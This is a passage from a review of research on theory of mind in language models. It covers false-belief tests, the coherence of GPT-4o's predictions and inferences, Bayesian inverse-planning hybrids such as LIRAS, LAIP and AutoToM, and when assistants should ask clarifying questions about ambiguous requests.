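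The effect of "thinks" appears late in training and persists. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) used the same passages to test copies of the Olmo2 models saved at successive stages of training. Accuracy rose above chance only in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, towards the end of the first stage of pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Pythia models of similar size, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance. Even then, the two Olmo2 models recognised a false belief only if the sentence used a word like "thinks", and did worse than chance if it described the character going to look. Later training on instructions and preferred answers improved the larger model's accuracy on these passages but didn't remove the effect of "thinks".

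That model also made Ullman's error about Mark. In one passage, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge. The model was generally able to identify who had moved an object, yet after "thinks" it tended to favour the old location even for the person who had moved it. (Its account of the events had gaps as well, so some errors about beliefs may come from losing track of the scene.)

Success on these stories doesn't have to involve anything specific to minds, either. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies components in Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components respond to a photograph that no longer matches the scene. The paper doesn't rule out further mechanisms for beliefs, but a model could evidently do well on these stories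 by treating John's belief as an out-of-date record. It would still need to connect that record with what John wants and what he does.

### From predictions to the explanations they imply

Muchovej, Lee and colleagues at Yale tested this connection in GPT-4o in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (2025). They built ContainerWorld, a small world that they could describe completely. John stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box, and a covered basket stands about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. John has a belief about what each container holds, which may be wrong, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The nine possible pairs of contents, nine pairs of beliefs and three sets of likes make 243 scenes.

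The researchers first described each scene and asked which container John would take a piece of fruit from. GPT-4o's probabilities for "box" and "basket" are its likelihoods. In separate queries they told it what John did and asked what he likes, what he believes, or both. Bayes' rule connects the two sets of answers:

P(likes | action, beliefs, contents) ∝ P(action | likes, beliefs, contents)

The formula in this version of the study has no separate prior because it gives each possible set of likes the same weight.

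In the scene where John believes the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, suppose a model makes the predictions in the second column (the numbers are invented). Dividing each prediction by the column's total, 1.90, gives what the model should infer when John opens the box. The last column does the same for the basket, using likelihoods of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.95, which total 1.10.

| John likes | Predicted probability of the box | Implied inference if he opens the box | Implied inference if he goes to the basket |
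|---|---|---|---|
| Both fruits | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Only apples | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Only oranges | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

If John crosses the room, he almost certainly likes only oranges. If he opens the box, he likes apples, but we can't tell whether he also likes oranges.

Muchovej and colleagues compared these implied inferences with the model's actual ones in two ways. The strict measure is the correlation between the two sets of probabilities over all scenes. For the lenient measure, they put the mental state that the model inferred back into the prediction task and checked whether the model then predicted the action that John took. Suppose John opens the box and the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to his liking only apples. Its predictions imply 0.50, so this answer counts against it on the strict measure. The answer passes the lenient measure because the model predicts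 that someone who likes only apples will open the box. If the model had answered "only oranges", it would have failed both.

### What GPT-4o predicted and inferred

The group repeated everything in MovieWorld, where Alex has to wait rather than walk. He is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. He believes that each is action, romance or both. Each lasts two hours, so he can see only one. Every scene in ContainerWorld has a counterpart in MovieWorld.

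In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o's inferences did not correlate positively with the inferences its predictions implied, whether it was inferring likes, beliefs or both. The table gives the strict results for MovieWorld, along with figures from *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the study. The last column shows how well the inferences in one world correlated with the matching inferences in the other.

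| Inferred | MovieWorld, strict (r) | MovieWorld, lenient | ContainerWorld, lenient | Between worlds (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.57 | 83.5% | 57.6% | 0.18 |
| Beliefs | 0.03 | 81.1% | 77.6% | 0.78 |
| Both at once | 0.13 | 88.9% | 55.6% | 0.39 |

GPT-4o's predictions of what the character would do correlated at 0.48 between the worlds. The researchers expected an observer with a single theory of how minds produce behaviour to score at or near the maximum on all of these measures.

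The 2026 version of *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues) concludes that GPT-4o approximates human judgements in the simpler task. The "human judgements" in that comparison come from a rule that weighs beliefs, likes and effort, not from human participants. Under this rule, John goes to the basket only when he believes the box contains nothing but the fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o agreed with the rule in 87.2% of scenes in ContainerWorld and 60.1% in MovieWorld.

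Both percentages need a baseline. The rule gives "box" in 207 of the 243 scenes, so always answering "box" would match it 85% of the time. But GPT-4o answered "box" in only 74% of scenes. Together, the two percentages imply that it answered "basket" in 34 of the 36 scenes where the rule does, and in 29 of the other 207, so it was clearly using John's beliefs and likes.

The same arithmetic for MovieWorld shows that GPT-4o erred only towards the later film. It chose that film in all 36 scenes where the rule gives that answer, but also in 97 of the 207 where the rule gives the earlier one. Some of those 97 choices are defensible, because the two worlds differ slightly. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed basket, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance. A fan of both genres might also be happy to wait for a film that combines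 them. These two reasons could account for at most 36 of the 97 cases, though, so GPT-4o seems to have treated an 85-minute wait as less burdensome than a fifty-step walk.

### Why a strange observer could pass

GPT-4o's disagreement with the rule doesn't affect the comparison between its predictions and its inferences, because the likelihoods come from GPT-4o's own predictions. Muchovej and colleagues chose this design deliberately. They argue that theories of mind differ between children and adults and vary somewhat across cultures, so a language model might have one that no human shares. A test that scores answers against human ones would miss such a theory.

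An observer might believe that people seek out what they dislike. It would predict that John, who likes only apples, will go to the oranges. If it saw him take an orange, it would infer that he likes apples. Both answers would be wrong on an ordinary test, but they are consistent on this one. The observer resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair of planner and goal. Consistency doesn't make its explanations true, so they would be useless for choosing John a present. But the observer would have a theory, and someone who knew it could predict the observer's answers in a new scene.

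### How much the disagreement proves

Muchovej and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences is too strong for MovieWorld. There, the correlation for likes was 0.57, and inferred states reproduced the observed action more than 80% of the time.

The lenient percentages also need to be compared with a baseline of 50%. An observer who ignored what John did, and inferred the same mental state whichever container he opened, would score 50% because that state predicts opening only one of the two containers. When GPT-4o had to infer beliefs and likes together, it scored 55.6% in ContainerWorld, hardly better than the baseline, and 88.9% in MovieWorld, which is good. But each world had only 18 such questions, so the scores amount to 10 and 16 correct answers.

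The strict measure has a different weakness, which is that it assumes a flat prior over John's beliefs. Each question about his beliefs also stated what the containers really held. A model might reasonably assume that John was right about them, since people usually know what is in the box next to them. It would then give similar answers about his beliefs in both worlds, and those answers would bear little relation to the beliefs its predictions imply under a flat prior. GPT-4o showed this pattern. Its answers about beliefs had a correlation of 0.78 between the worlds, but only 0.03 with the implied beliefs in MovieWorld. One could test this explanation by asking the model about John's beliefs before he moves and using the answers as the prior. Without such a test, the low correlation for beliefs is weak evidence of incoherence.

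The way the researchers measured probabilities may have added noise. They made GPT-4o reply in a fixed data format and took the probabilities of the words it could put in each slot. The model splits "dislikes" into "dis" and "likes", so the method overestimates the probability of that answer. Muchovej and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because it applies to all their tasks. The model also fills the slots in order, so its probability for oranges depends on what it has just written about apples. In the worked example, once John has opened the box, there is about an even chance that he likes oranges if he likes apples, but he almost certainly likes oranges if he doesn't like apples.

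GPT-4o also had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. Each question was a separate query, so it never saw its earlier predictions. People might be inconsistent under these conditions too, but no human participants did both tasks. The campus study by Baker and colleagues doesn't show whether they would be, because its likelihoods came from a model of a rational planner rather than the participants' own predictions.

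Finally, the results come from one model, the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to perform similarly but didn't test any. Their method needs access to word probabilities, which ruled out Claude 3.5. It would also need to change for models that reason before answering, because the probabilities of the final words would mostly reflect a decision the model had already made. Researchers could instead ask each question many times and count the answers.

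### Reasoning models and the mouldy crisps

The closest evidence on reasoning models comes from a different kind of test. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and checked by human annotators. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps in it at the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once the model is told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. A later version of the study includes GPT-5 and other reasoning models.

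| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The last four models reason before they answer. In at least 34% of the stories, GPT-5 must have judged correctly that the character was unaware of something but then predicted that the character would act as if they knew. The figure for o1-preview is at least 11%. Reasoning helped some models more than others. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 predicted behaviour no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did without it.

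Reasoning doesn't help if it leaves out what the character knows. In another story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. The story gives the neighbour no reason to suspect a snake. But when GPT-4o was told to think step by step, it reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would keep away and call animal control.

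Gu and colleagues also tried adding the model's own answer about what the character knew to the next prompt. Accuracy in predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models could therefore use the character's ignorance to predict behaviour when reminded of it, and their failures usually occurred because they didn't consider it unprompted. GPT-4o's separate queries in ContainerWorld included no such reminder. Judgements of whether the behaviour was reasonable improved less evenly, to 84.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 42.2% for GPT-4o. That question is also more open to interpretation, since someone who unknowingly buys mouldy crisps is still making a mistake.

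SimpleToM doesn't test whether a model can infer a mental state from an action, and it assumes the ordinary human link between the two. The main character in its stories is always unaware, so a model that always treated the character as unaware would score 100% on the question about knowledge. The same bias could explain part of the improvement after the reminder. GPT-5's 98.5% would be easier to interpret if the test also included stories with different right answers, such as one where Mary has opened the can and looked inside.

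## Language models combined with explicit models of planning

GPT-4o's explanations in ContainerWorld did not follow from its own predictions. A program could ensure that the explanations follow by using the model only for predictions, applying Bayes' rule to them and reporting the result as the explanation. Several research groups have built similar hybrid systems, in which a language model reads the scene and proposes what the agent might want or believe. A separate procedure then calculates which proposal best accounts for what the agent did.

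The likelihoods can come from a planning program, which works out what an efficient agent would do to reach each goal, or from the language model's own predictions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an early hybrid that inferred goals from actions and ambiguous instructions. The hybrid beat GPT-4V and came close to human raters.

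### From a picture to a probability

LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis), the system that Ying and colleagues built, uses a planner. In one of its test games a player walks through a maze to reach one of four gems, and some of the gems are behind locked doors. The observer reads the rules, watches the first moves and rates how likely each gem is to be the goal. LIRAS does this in four steps:

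1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight Google model, translates the written rules into a formal planning domain, like the one for Blocks World. If the code is invalid, Gemini writes another version.
2. Gemini describes the player in a fixed format: the possible goals, how much of the maze the player can see, what each action costs and how reliably the player picks the best one.
3. Gemini looks at each video frame one square at a time and records what is there. The program then works out the player's moves from the differences between frames.
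4. A planner finds the cheapest route to each gem. From the costs, the program calculates how probable each observed move would be under each goal, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior.

In one scene, the player takes a few steps up and then turns right. Gem B is on the right and needs no key. The other gems need blue keys, and the nearest blue keys are on the left. Gem A is behind two blue doors. If each key opens only one door, a player who wanted A, C or D would have gone left first, so the right turn suggests that the player wants B. If a key can open any number of doors, a single key at the top right is enough to reach A, so the player could want either A or B.

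A simplified example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose the player can step only left or right, and each of the four gems is equally likely to be the goal before the player moves. A step in the wrong direction adds two moves, one out and one back. If the probability of a step is proportional to exp(−n), where n is the number of moves needed to reach the gem starting with that step, the player steps in the better direction with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and in the worse one with probability 0.12.

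| Goal | Likelihood of a step right, single-use keys | Posterior | Likelihood, reusable keys | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem A | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Gem B | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Gem C | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gem D | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The pictures were identical under both rules, so the two versions of the scene differed only in whether keys could be reused. People favoured B with single-use keys and rated A and B almost equal with reusable ones, and so did LIRAS. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did the reverse. An explanation that appears to be o3's describes the correct plan for reaching A with one key, but gives A only 10 points out of 100 because the plan is long. A long plan may justify a lower prior probability that someone would choose that goal, but it doesn't make a player who has chosen it less likely to step right.

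Ying and colleagues also used the campus food-truck task from the study by Baker and colleagues, and a task in which an astronaut crosses alien terrain and can pick up packages on the way. The observer judges how hard each terrain is for the astronaut to cross and how much each package is worth to him. The table shows correlations with people's judgements. In the third column, Gemini had the formal description it had written for LIRAS but had to estimate the probabilities itself.

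| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | Gemini with formal description | o3 alone | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gems: single-use keys | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
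| Gems: two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gems: key and door differ in colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Gems: two players | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Gemini's formal descriptions were good enough for the planner to produce human-like answers, but they did little to help Gemini itself on the truck and astronaut tasks. They seem to have helped it somewhat in most of the gem games.

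In four of the five gem games, o3 did about as well as LIRAS, and neither had much room to improve, since the answers of one half of the human participants correlated with those of the other half at only 0.73 to 0.80. The game with reusable keys is the exception, but it had just 16 scenes and the uncertainty ranges overlap. o3 was clearly worse on the food trucks. Some of that gap could come from misreading the pictures, because o3 had to interpret whole frames while LIRAS read them square by square.

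### One hypothesis at a time

LAIP (LLM-augmented inverse planning), by Gelpí and colleagues, uses a language model instead of a planner. For each hypothesis about the agent, the language model predicts what the agent would probably do next if that hypothesis were true. After the agent acts, LAIP uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.

The main test is a written variant of the food truck story with three restaurants. A man walks past an open Chinese restaurant until he can see that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. He evidently likes Japanese food best, Chinese second and Mexican least. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about his tastes, which every method used. LAIP gave the correct one a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% with step-by-step reasoning. ReAct and Reflexion, which have the model reason and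 reflect repeatedly, gave it at most 3.7%. They became more confident that he preferred Chinese food, which matches the surface cue of what he ate.

In the other version of the story, the Japanese restaurant is open and he turns back anyway. LAIP's probability for the same hypothesis fell to 0.3%, while GPT-4o's direct answer changed little, from 1.2% to 1.9%.

Gelpí and colleagues then tried ten routes and seven language models, and compared the answers with those of an ideal observer that applies Bayes' rule exactly. These are the correlations for five of the models:

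| Model | Asked directly | Step by step | LAIP in a single prompt | Separate prompts, model applies Bayes' rule | Separate prompts, program applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.15 | −0.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.62 |

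GPT-4o could do the arithmetic as well as the program, but without instructions it did not estimate how likely each move would be under each hypothesis. A single prompt that spelt out this procedure closed most of the gap between GPT-4o and the program. The weaker models also needed the program to do the arithmetic.

No people did the restaurant task. Gelpí and colleagues argue that the answers are probably human-like because similar ideal observers have matched people before, a reasonable but indirect argument. They have human scores for the 300 questions about goals in MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching a flat for objects. People averaged 74.0%, compared with 67.5% for LAIP with GPT-4 and 34.0% for GPT-4 alone.

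Each question has two options, so GPT-4 did worse than chance. On questions where the person's beliefs had changed during the search, it scored 2.7%, which means it was using the evidence but almost always drawing the wrong conclusion from it. LAIP scored 80.4% on those questions, above the human 65.0%, but 46.6% on questions about people with false beliefs, far below the human 76.7%. LAIP's overall score was close to the human average, but it made different mistakes than people did.

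### Choosing what to model

An observer has to consider the man's beliefs about the restaurants, but can ignore a player's beliefs when the player sees the whole maze. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes this choice for each question. It starts with a small model of the agent and adds goals, beliefs, observations or earlier moments if they make the answer more certain. A language model estimates all the probabilities.

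In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. AutoToM's first model included only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believed, and gave a probability of 0.50 that she believed the roses were fresh. AutoToM then added her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal wouldn't use roses she thought were damaged, so the probability rose to 0.97.

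AutoToM scores a model of the agent by how certain its answer is, minus a small penalty for each hidden variable, and stops once the score passes a threshold. With the settings in this example, it would have accepted any answer that was more than about 67% certain on a question with two possible answers. A bad model can also produce a highly certain answer, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes misses an important variable.

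They compared AutoToM with three reasoning models on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | Best of the reasoning models | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 89.4% (DeepSeek-R1) | 88.3% |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 86.9% (o3-mini-high) | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 64.7% (o3-mini-high) | 83.0% |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 82.6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 75.0% (o3-mini-high) | 72.5% |

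AutoToM averaged 82.4%, compared with 74.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best single reasoning model, and 63.4% for GPT-4o. But at least one reasoning model matched or beat it on every benchmark except MMToM-QA. AutoToM's advantages in these results were that it was consistently good and did much better on the benchmark with exceptionally long descriptions.

Its comparison with human judgements is more convincing. For the dot in the maze, where everything is visible, AutoToM's judgements correlated with people's at 0.93 and o3-mini-high's at 0.97. For the food trucks, where the student can't see everything, AutoToM reached 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, compared with 0.52 and 0.03 for o3-mini-high and 0.58 and 0.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All three models worked from written captions, so misread pictures can't explain why the reasoning models did worse on the food trucks.

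In a simulated home, a helper that used AutoToM to infer a person's goal got the person's household task done 27.7% faster. A helper that used GPT-4o alone got it done 6.8% faster, barely more than the 6.3% from guessing goals at random.

### Which part was missing?

These gains may mean that the language models either couldn't do the inference step or didn't do it unprompted. The evidence for this is good, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a usable description of the scene but still couldn't infer much from it. GPT-4o listed the right hypothesis but gave it a probability of only 1.2%. It could follow the inference procedure when told to, much as GPT-4 in the earlier results understood David's remark once someone pointed it to the next step.

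The other reading is that the language model does the hardest part, which is proposing the right hypotheses in a new situation. Bayesian programs had done the inference for years, but only in worlds that researchers had described by hand. *Who Knows What* (2026) notes that the Bayesian approach gives a principled account of behaviour only once the relevant variables have been specified. Two earlier hybrids, BIP-ALM and LIMP, used a language model but kept a fixed structure for the agent's mind. They averaged 42.1% and 48.9% on AutoToM's five benchmarks, worse than GPT-4o alone.

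That comparison shows that flexibility is useful, but it hardly tests whether a language model can propose an unexpected goal. The benchmarks are multiple choice, the maze has only four gems, and the campus has only three kinds of truck. Even the household tests, where the system has to propose goals, cover only a handful of chores.

The least restricted test is a story by Gelpí and colleagues. Carol is booking a restaurant for Alice's surprise party and has seen what Alice ate on four occasions. On one occasion they were in a small town with only fast food and coffee shops, and on another Alice was ill. LAIP generated 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes and six possible actions for each scene. It gave a combined probability of 0.37 to Thai and Indian food, which Alice did like. GPT-4o, asked directly, gave these 0.05 and gave 0.62 to comfort food, cheap food and simple home cooking. LAIP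 treated a plain meal as weak evidence of Alice's tastes when she was ill or had no other choice.

LAIP was worse at identifying what Alice did like. She ate Thai food once and never ate Indian or Mexican food, yet LAIP gave Thai and Indian 0.19 each and Mexican 0.15. These results also come from a single story, and Alice was a language model too.

### Missing goals, odd agents and the cost of computing

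Bayes' rule divides the probability among the hypotheses on the list, so it can't find a goal that nobody proposed. If the woman who walks past the café is going to the dentist, an observer who has considered only coffee and a letter will still be 77% sure about the letter. LAIP's list for Alice included a cuisine "completely unexpected and unknown to you", which received a probability of 0.06. Such an entry can indicate that something is missing, but it is hard to say how someone with an unknown taste would behave, and Carol can't use the entry to choose a restaurant.

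The same applies to the rules of the world. Ying and colleagues say that LIRAS needs explicit rules, including ones people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through buildings. Adding a planner would therefore not be enough to fix the car wash failure. If the language model didn't write down that the car has to be at the car wash, the planner would still tell the user to walk.

LIRAS also assumes that agents are roughly rational, so it would draw the wrong conclusion about someone who takes a longer route out of habit. LAIP can include hypotheses in which the agent is irrational. When the man turned away from the open Japanese restaurant, LAIP gave 42% probability to three hypotheses under which he had weak preferences or chose at random, compared with 13% when GPT-4o answered directly. But LAIP relies on the language model to predict what people would do, and the model's assumptions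 are harder to inspect than a planner's.

The amount of computation grows quickly because the possibilities multiply. LIRAS considers every combination of goal, belief, reward and cost, so four goals, five beliefs and three sets of costs make 60 cases. LAIP queries the language model separately for each hypothesis at every step. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot system whose language model predicts plausible actions under every candidate goal, then evaluates how well each prediction fits what the person did. This avoids computing a separate optimal plan for each goal.

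Hybrids can use less computation than a language model reasoning at length, though. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation per question for the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on MMToM-QA. AutoToM needed about five times as much as a direct answer, while reasoning at length needed 33 times as much. AutoToM raised accuracy from 54.5% to 67.5%, but reasoning left it at 54.0%.

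### Have newer reasoning models caught up?

*MindZero* also has the most recent comparison of hybrids with language models alone. The comparison covers MMToM-QA and a new grid task, in which someone moves towards coloured objects to put two of them together. Both tests have two options per question. A dash means the study has no separate result.

| Model | MMToM-QA: alone | With thinking | In AutoToM | Grid: alone | With thinking | In AutoToM |
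|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 73.5% | 76.5% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | – | 80.2% | 68.0% | – | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.8% | – | – | 83.7% | – | – |

With thinking enabled, GPT-5.2 closed about three quarters of its gap to AutoToM on MMToM-QA. The remaining gap is three points, or 18 of the 600 questions, and could easily be chance. In 2025, the best reasoning model trailed AutoToM by 18 points on this benchmark.

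Progress on the grid task was uneven. GPT-5.2 did no better than chance, with or without thinking, while Gemini 3 Pro did well on its own. Gemini 3 Flash apparently did much worse with AutoToM, but the drop may come from the change of format. AutoToM can't read images, so it worked from a written list of coordinates and moves, whereas Gemini 3 Flash without AutoToM was given the picture. These models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better on both tasks.

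Zhang, Lu and colleagues' own approach was to train the inference into a small model. During training, the model proposes several hypotheses mᵢ about the agent's goal, with probabilities qᵢ, and receives a reward:

reward = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

A planner or another language model supplies the likelihoods, so nobody has to label the true goals. For a given set of hypotheses, the reward is highest when the model's probabilities equal the posterior from Bayes' rule. In the café example, the reward is −1.17 for the correct probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77, −1.35 for an even split, and −1.43 for complete confidence in the letter. The reward also rises when the model adds a hypothesis that explains the actions well.

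The prior matters because, as Baker and colleagues noted, an observer can always add things to a supposed goal. Without the prior, the model could get a high reward by listing every object in the flat as the person's goal, since any action would then make sense.

After this training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 34.8% to 77.8% on MMToM-QA, slightly above GPT-5.2 in AutoToM. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 37.7% to 95.0% on the grid. Both answered immediately, with about as little computation as before. So a small model can make this kind of inference without a separate program when it answers. But the training used thousands of similar scenes from the same sources, and the study doesn't show that the skill would carry over to other kinds of situations.

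Results for the helpers were also mixed. Twelve students did household tasks in a simulated flat. They finished 23.4% faster than they did alone when the helper used Gemini 3 Flash to infer their goals, and 19.7% faster when it used a small trained model, a difference that was not significant. In the grid, the trained models sped up the task by 23 to 25%, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 did not help. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. Those two models had to answer without reasoning first, because the helper had to act in real time. They also lacked a hint that the trained models had, that the person always goes to the nearer object first.

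## Ambiguous requests: when models ask and when they guess

The helpers in the simulated homes had to infer a person's goal from their movements. A chatbot or coding agent can also ask the user a *clarifying question* before acting, to find out which of several possible intents they have. Guessing is sometimes better, because questions take the user's time and the model may be able to find the answer itself.

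### What a question is worth

Suppose, to invent an example, that a user tells an assistant "Send the draft to Anna", and the address book contains two Annas, a colleague and a client. A right guess is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth −1, and a question costs 0.2 in delay and bother. If p is the probability of the likeliest reading, then:

value of guessing = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of asking = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

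Asking is better than guessing when 2p − 1 is less than 0.8, or when p is below 90%. An assistant that is 80% sure the user means the colleague should ask, because guessing is worth 0.6. If it is 95% sure, guessing is worth 0.9, so it should send the draft.

The more harm a wrong guess would do, the surer the assistant should be before guessing. If the draft contains something the client mustn't see, a wrong guess might be worth −9, and the assistant should ask unless it is more than 98% sure. If the assistant only prepares the email and leaves the user to press "send", a mistake is easy to undo, so a wrong guess might be worth −0.2 and the threshold falls to 83%.

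These sums assume that the question settles the matter. "Shall I attach it as a PDF?" leaves the assistant just as unsure about Anna, so it pays 0.2 for the question and still has to guess, for a total of 0.4. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, propose a way to choose better questions. They have several language models answer the same request and group the answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the disagreement is:

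E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose four models respond to "Give me some gift ideas", and two suggest books, one jewellery and one a cookery class. The entropy of their answers, E, is then 1.04, using natural logarithms. Asking about the recipient's age might leave the models split two against two, which lowers E to 0.69. Asking about the recipient's interests might bring them all into agreement, which lowers E to zero, so that is the better question. Yang and colleagues use this procedure to produce training examples for a model that then decides by itself whether to ask and what to ask about.

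Low disagreement among models doesn't prove that a request is clear, because they can share a mistaken reading. For example, 42 of 53 models agreed on walking to the car wash. Because models sometimes agree even when essential information is missing, Yang and colleagues have another model judge whether the request is complete, and a further model decide when that judgement conflicts with the level of disagreement.

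### Recognising ambiguity without asking

The question "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection where people had marked the ambiguous questions and written out their possible readings. Of the 1,000 questions, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each.

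When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When told to answer the same questions, they almost always answered without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Several models also called most of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. GPT-4 called few questions ambiguous, 15–27% of the ambiguous ones and about 10% of the unambiguous ones, so it hardly told the two kinds apart. In the answering task, Su and Cardie asked the models to answer directly, and nobody was there to reply to a question, so a model that follows instructions would rarely ask one.

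When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, average accuracy rose from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on the others. But the models asked for clarification even less often and became more inclined to call a question unambiguous. Passages about three films should make it easier to notice that "Annie" could mean any of them. The models seem to have treated the passages as evidence that they could answer, although passages that help answer each interpretation of a question don't indicate which one the user meant.

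*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do after their first clarifying question. It continues each of 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Please tell me about the seal", with six kinds of simulated user. One kind replies precisely, and the others reply vaguely, off the point, inconsistently or with false information, or refuse to clarify. The model should answer once it has the information it needs or the user has refused to say more, and otherwise it should ask again. Most of the ten models tested tended to answer too early, and performance fell as conversations grew longer.

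This test rewards models that keep asking questions, because four of the six kinds of user generally call for another one. A model that asked every time would choose correctly after the user's reply in roughly two thirds of cases. A real user who has given two vague answers may not have a better one, and might rather get a provisional answer than a third question.

People also misread questions and have their own ways of dealing with it. In one exchange on Reddit, someone asked why the TI-84 calculator was still "so huge" after 20 years. Another user explained why it was popular in schools, but the first had meant that it was bulky. Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, studied 500 exchanges from the same forum. They used a language model to sort the askers' replies, and among replies with clear feedback, about 44% said that the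 answer had missed the point. (People who are satisfied may be less likely to reply, so the true rate could be lower.)

When a question had no obvious reading, people tended to choose one and work out the meaning with the asker, while models tended to cover many readings in a single answer. When the user wants information, this is often a good substitute for a clarifying question, since a list of three actresses answers "Who played Annie?" and is quick to read. It doesn't work for actions, because sending the draft to both Annas would guarantee that the wrong one gets it.

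### Ambiguous to whom?

The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model may know only one of them. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers a question has, and *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers that a particular model knows. It proposes that a model should decline to answer if it knows none of them, answer if it knows one, and ask for clarification if it knows two or more.

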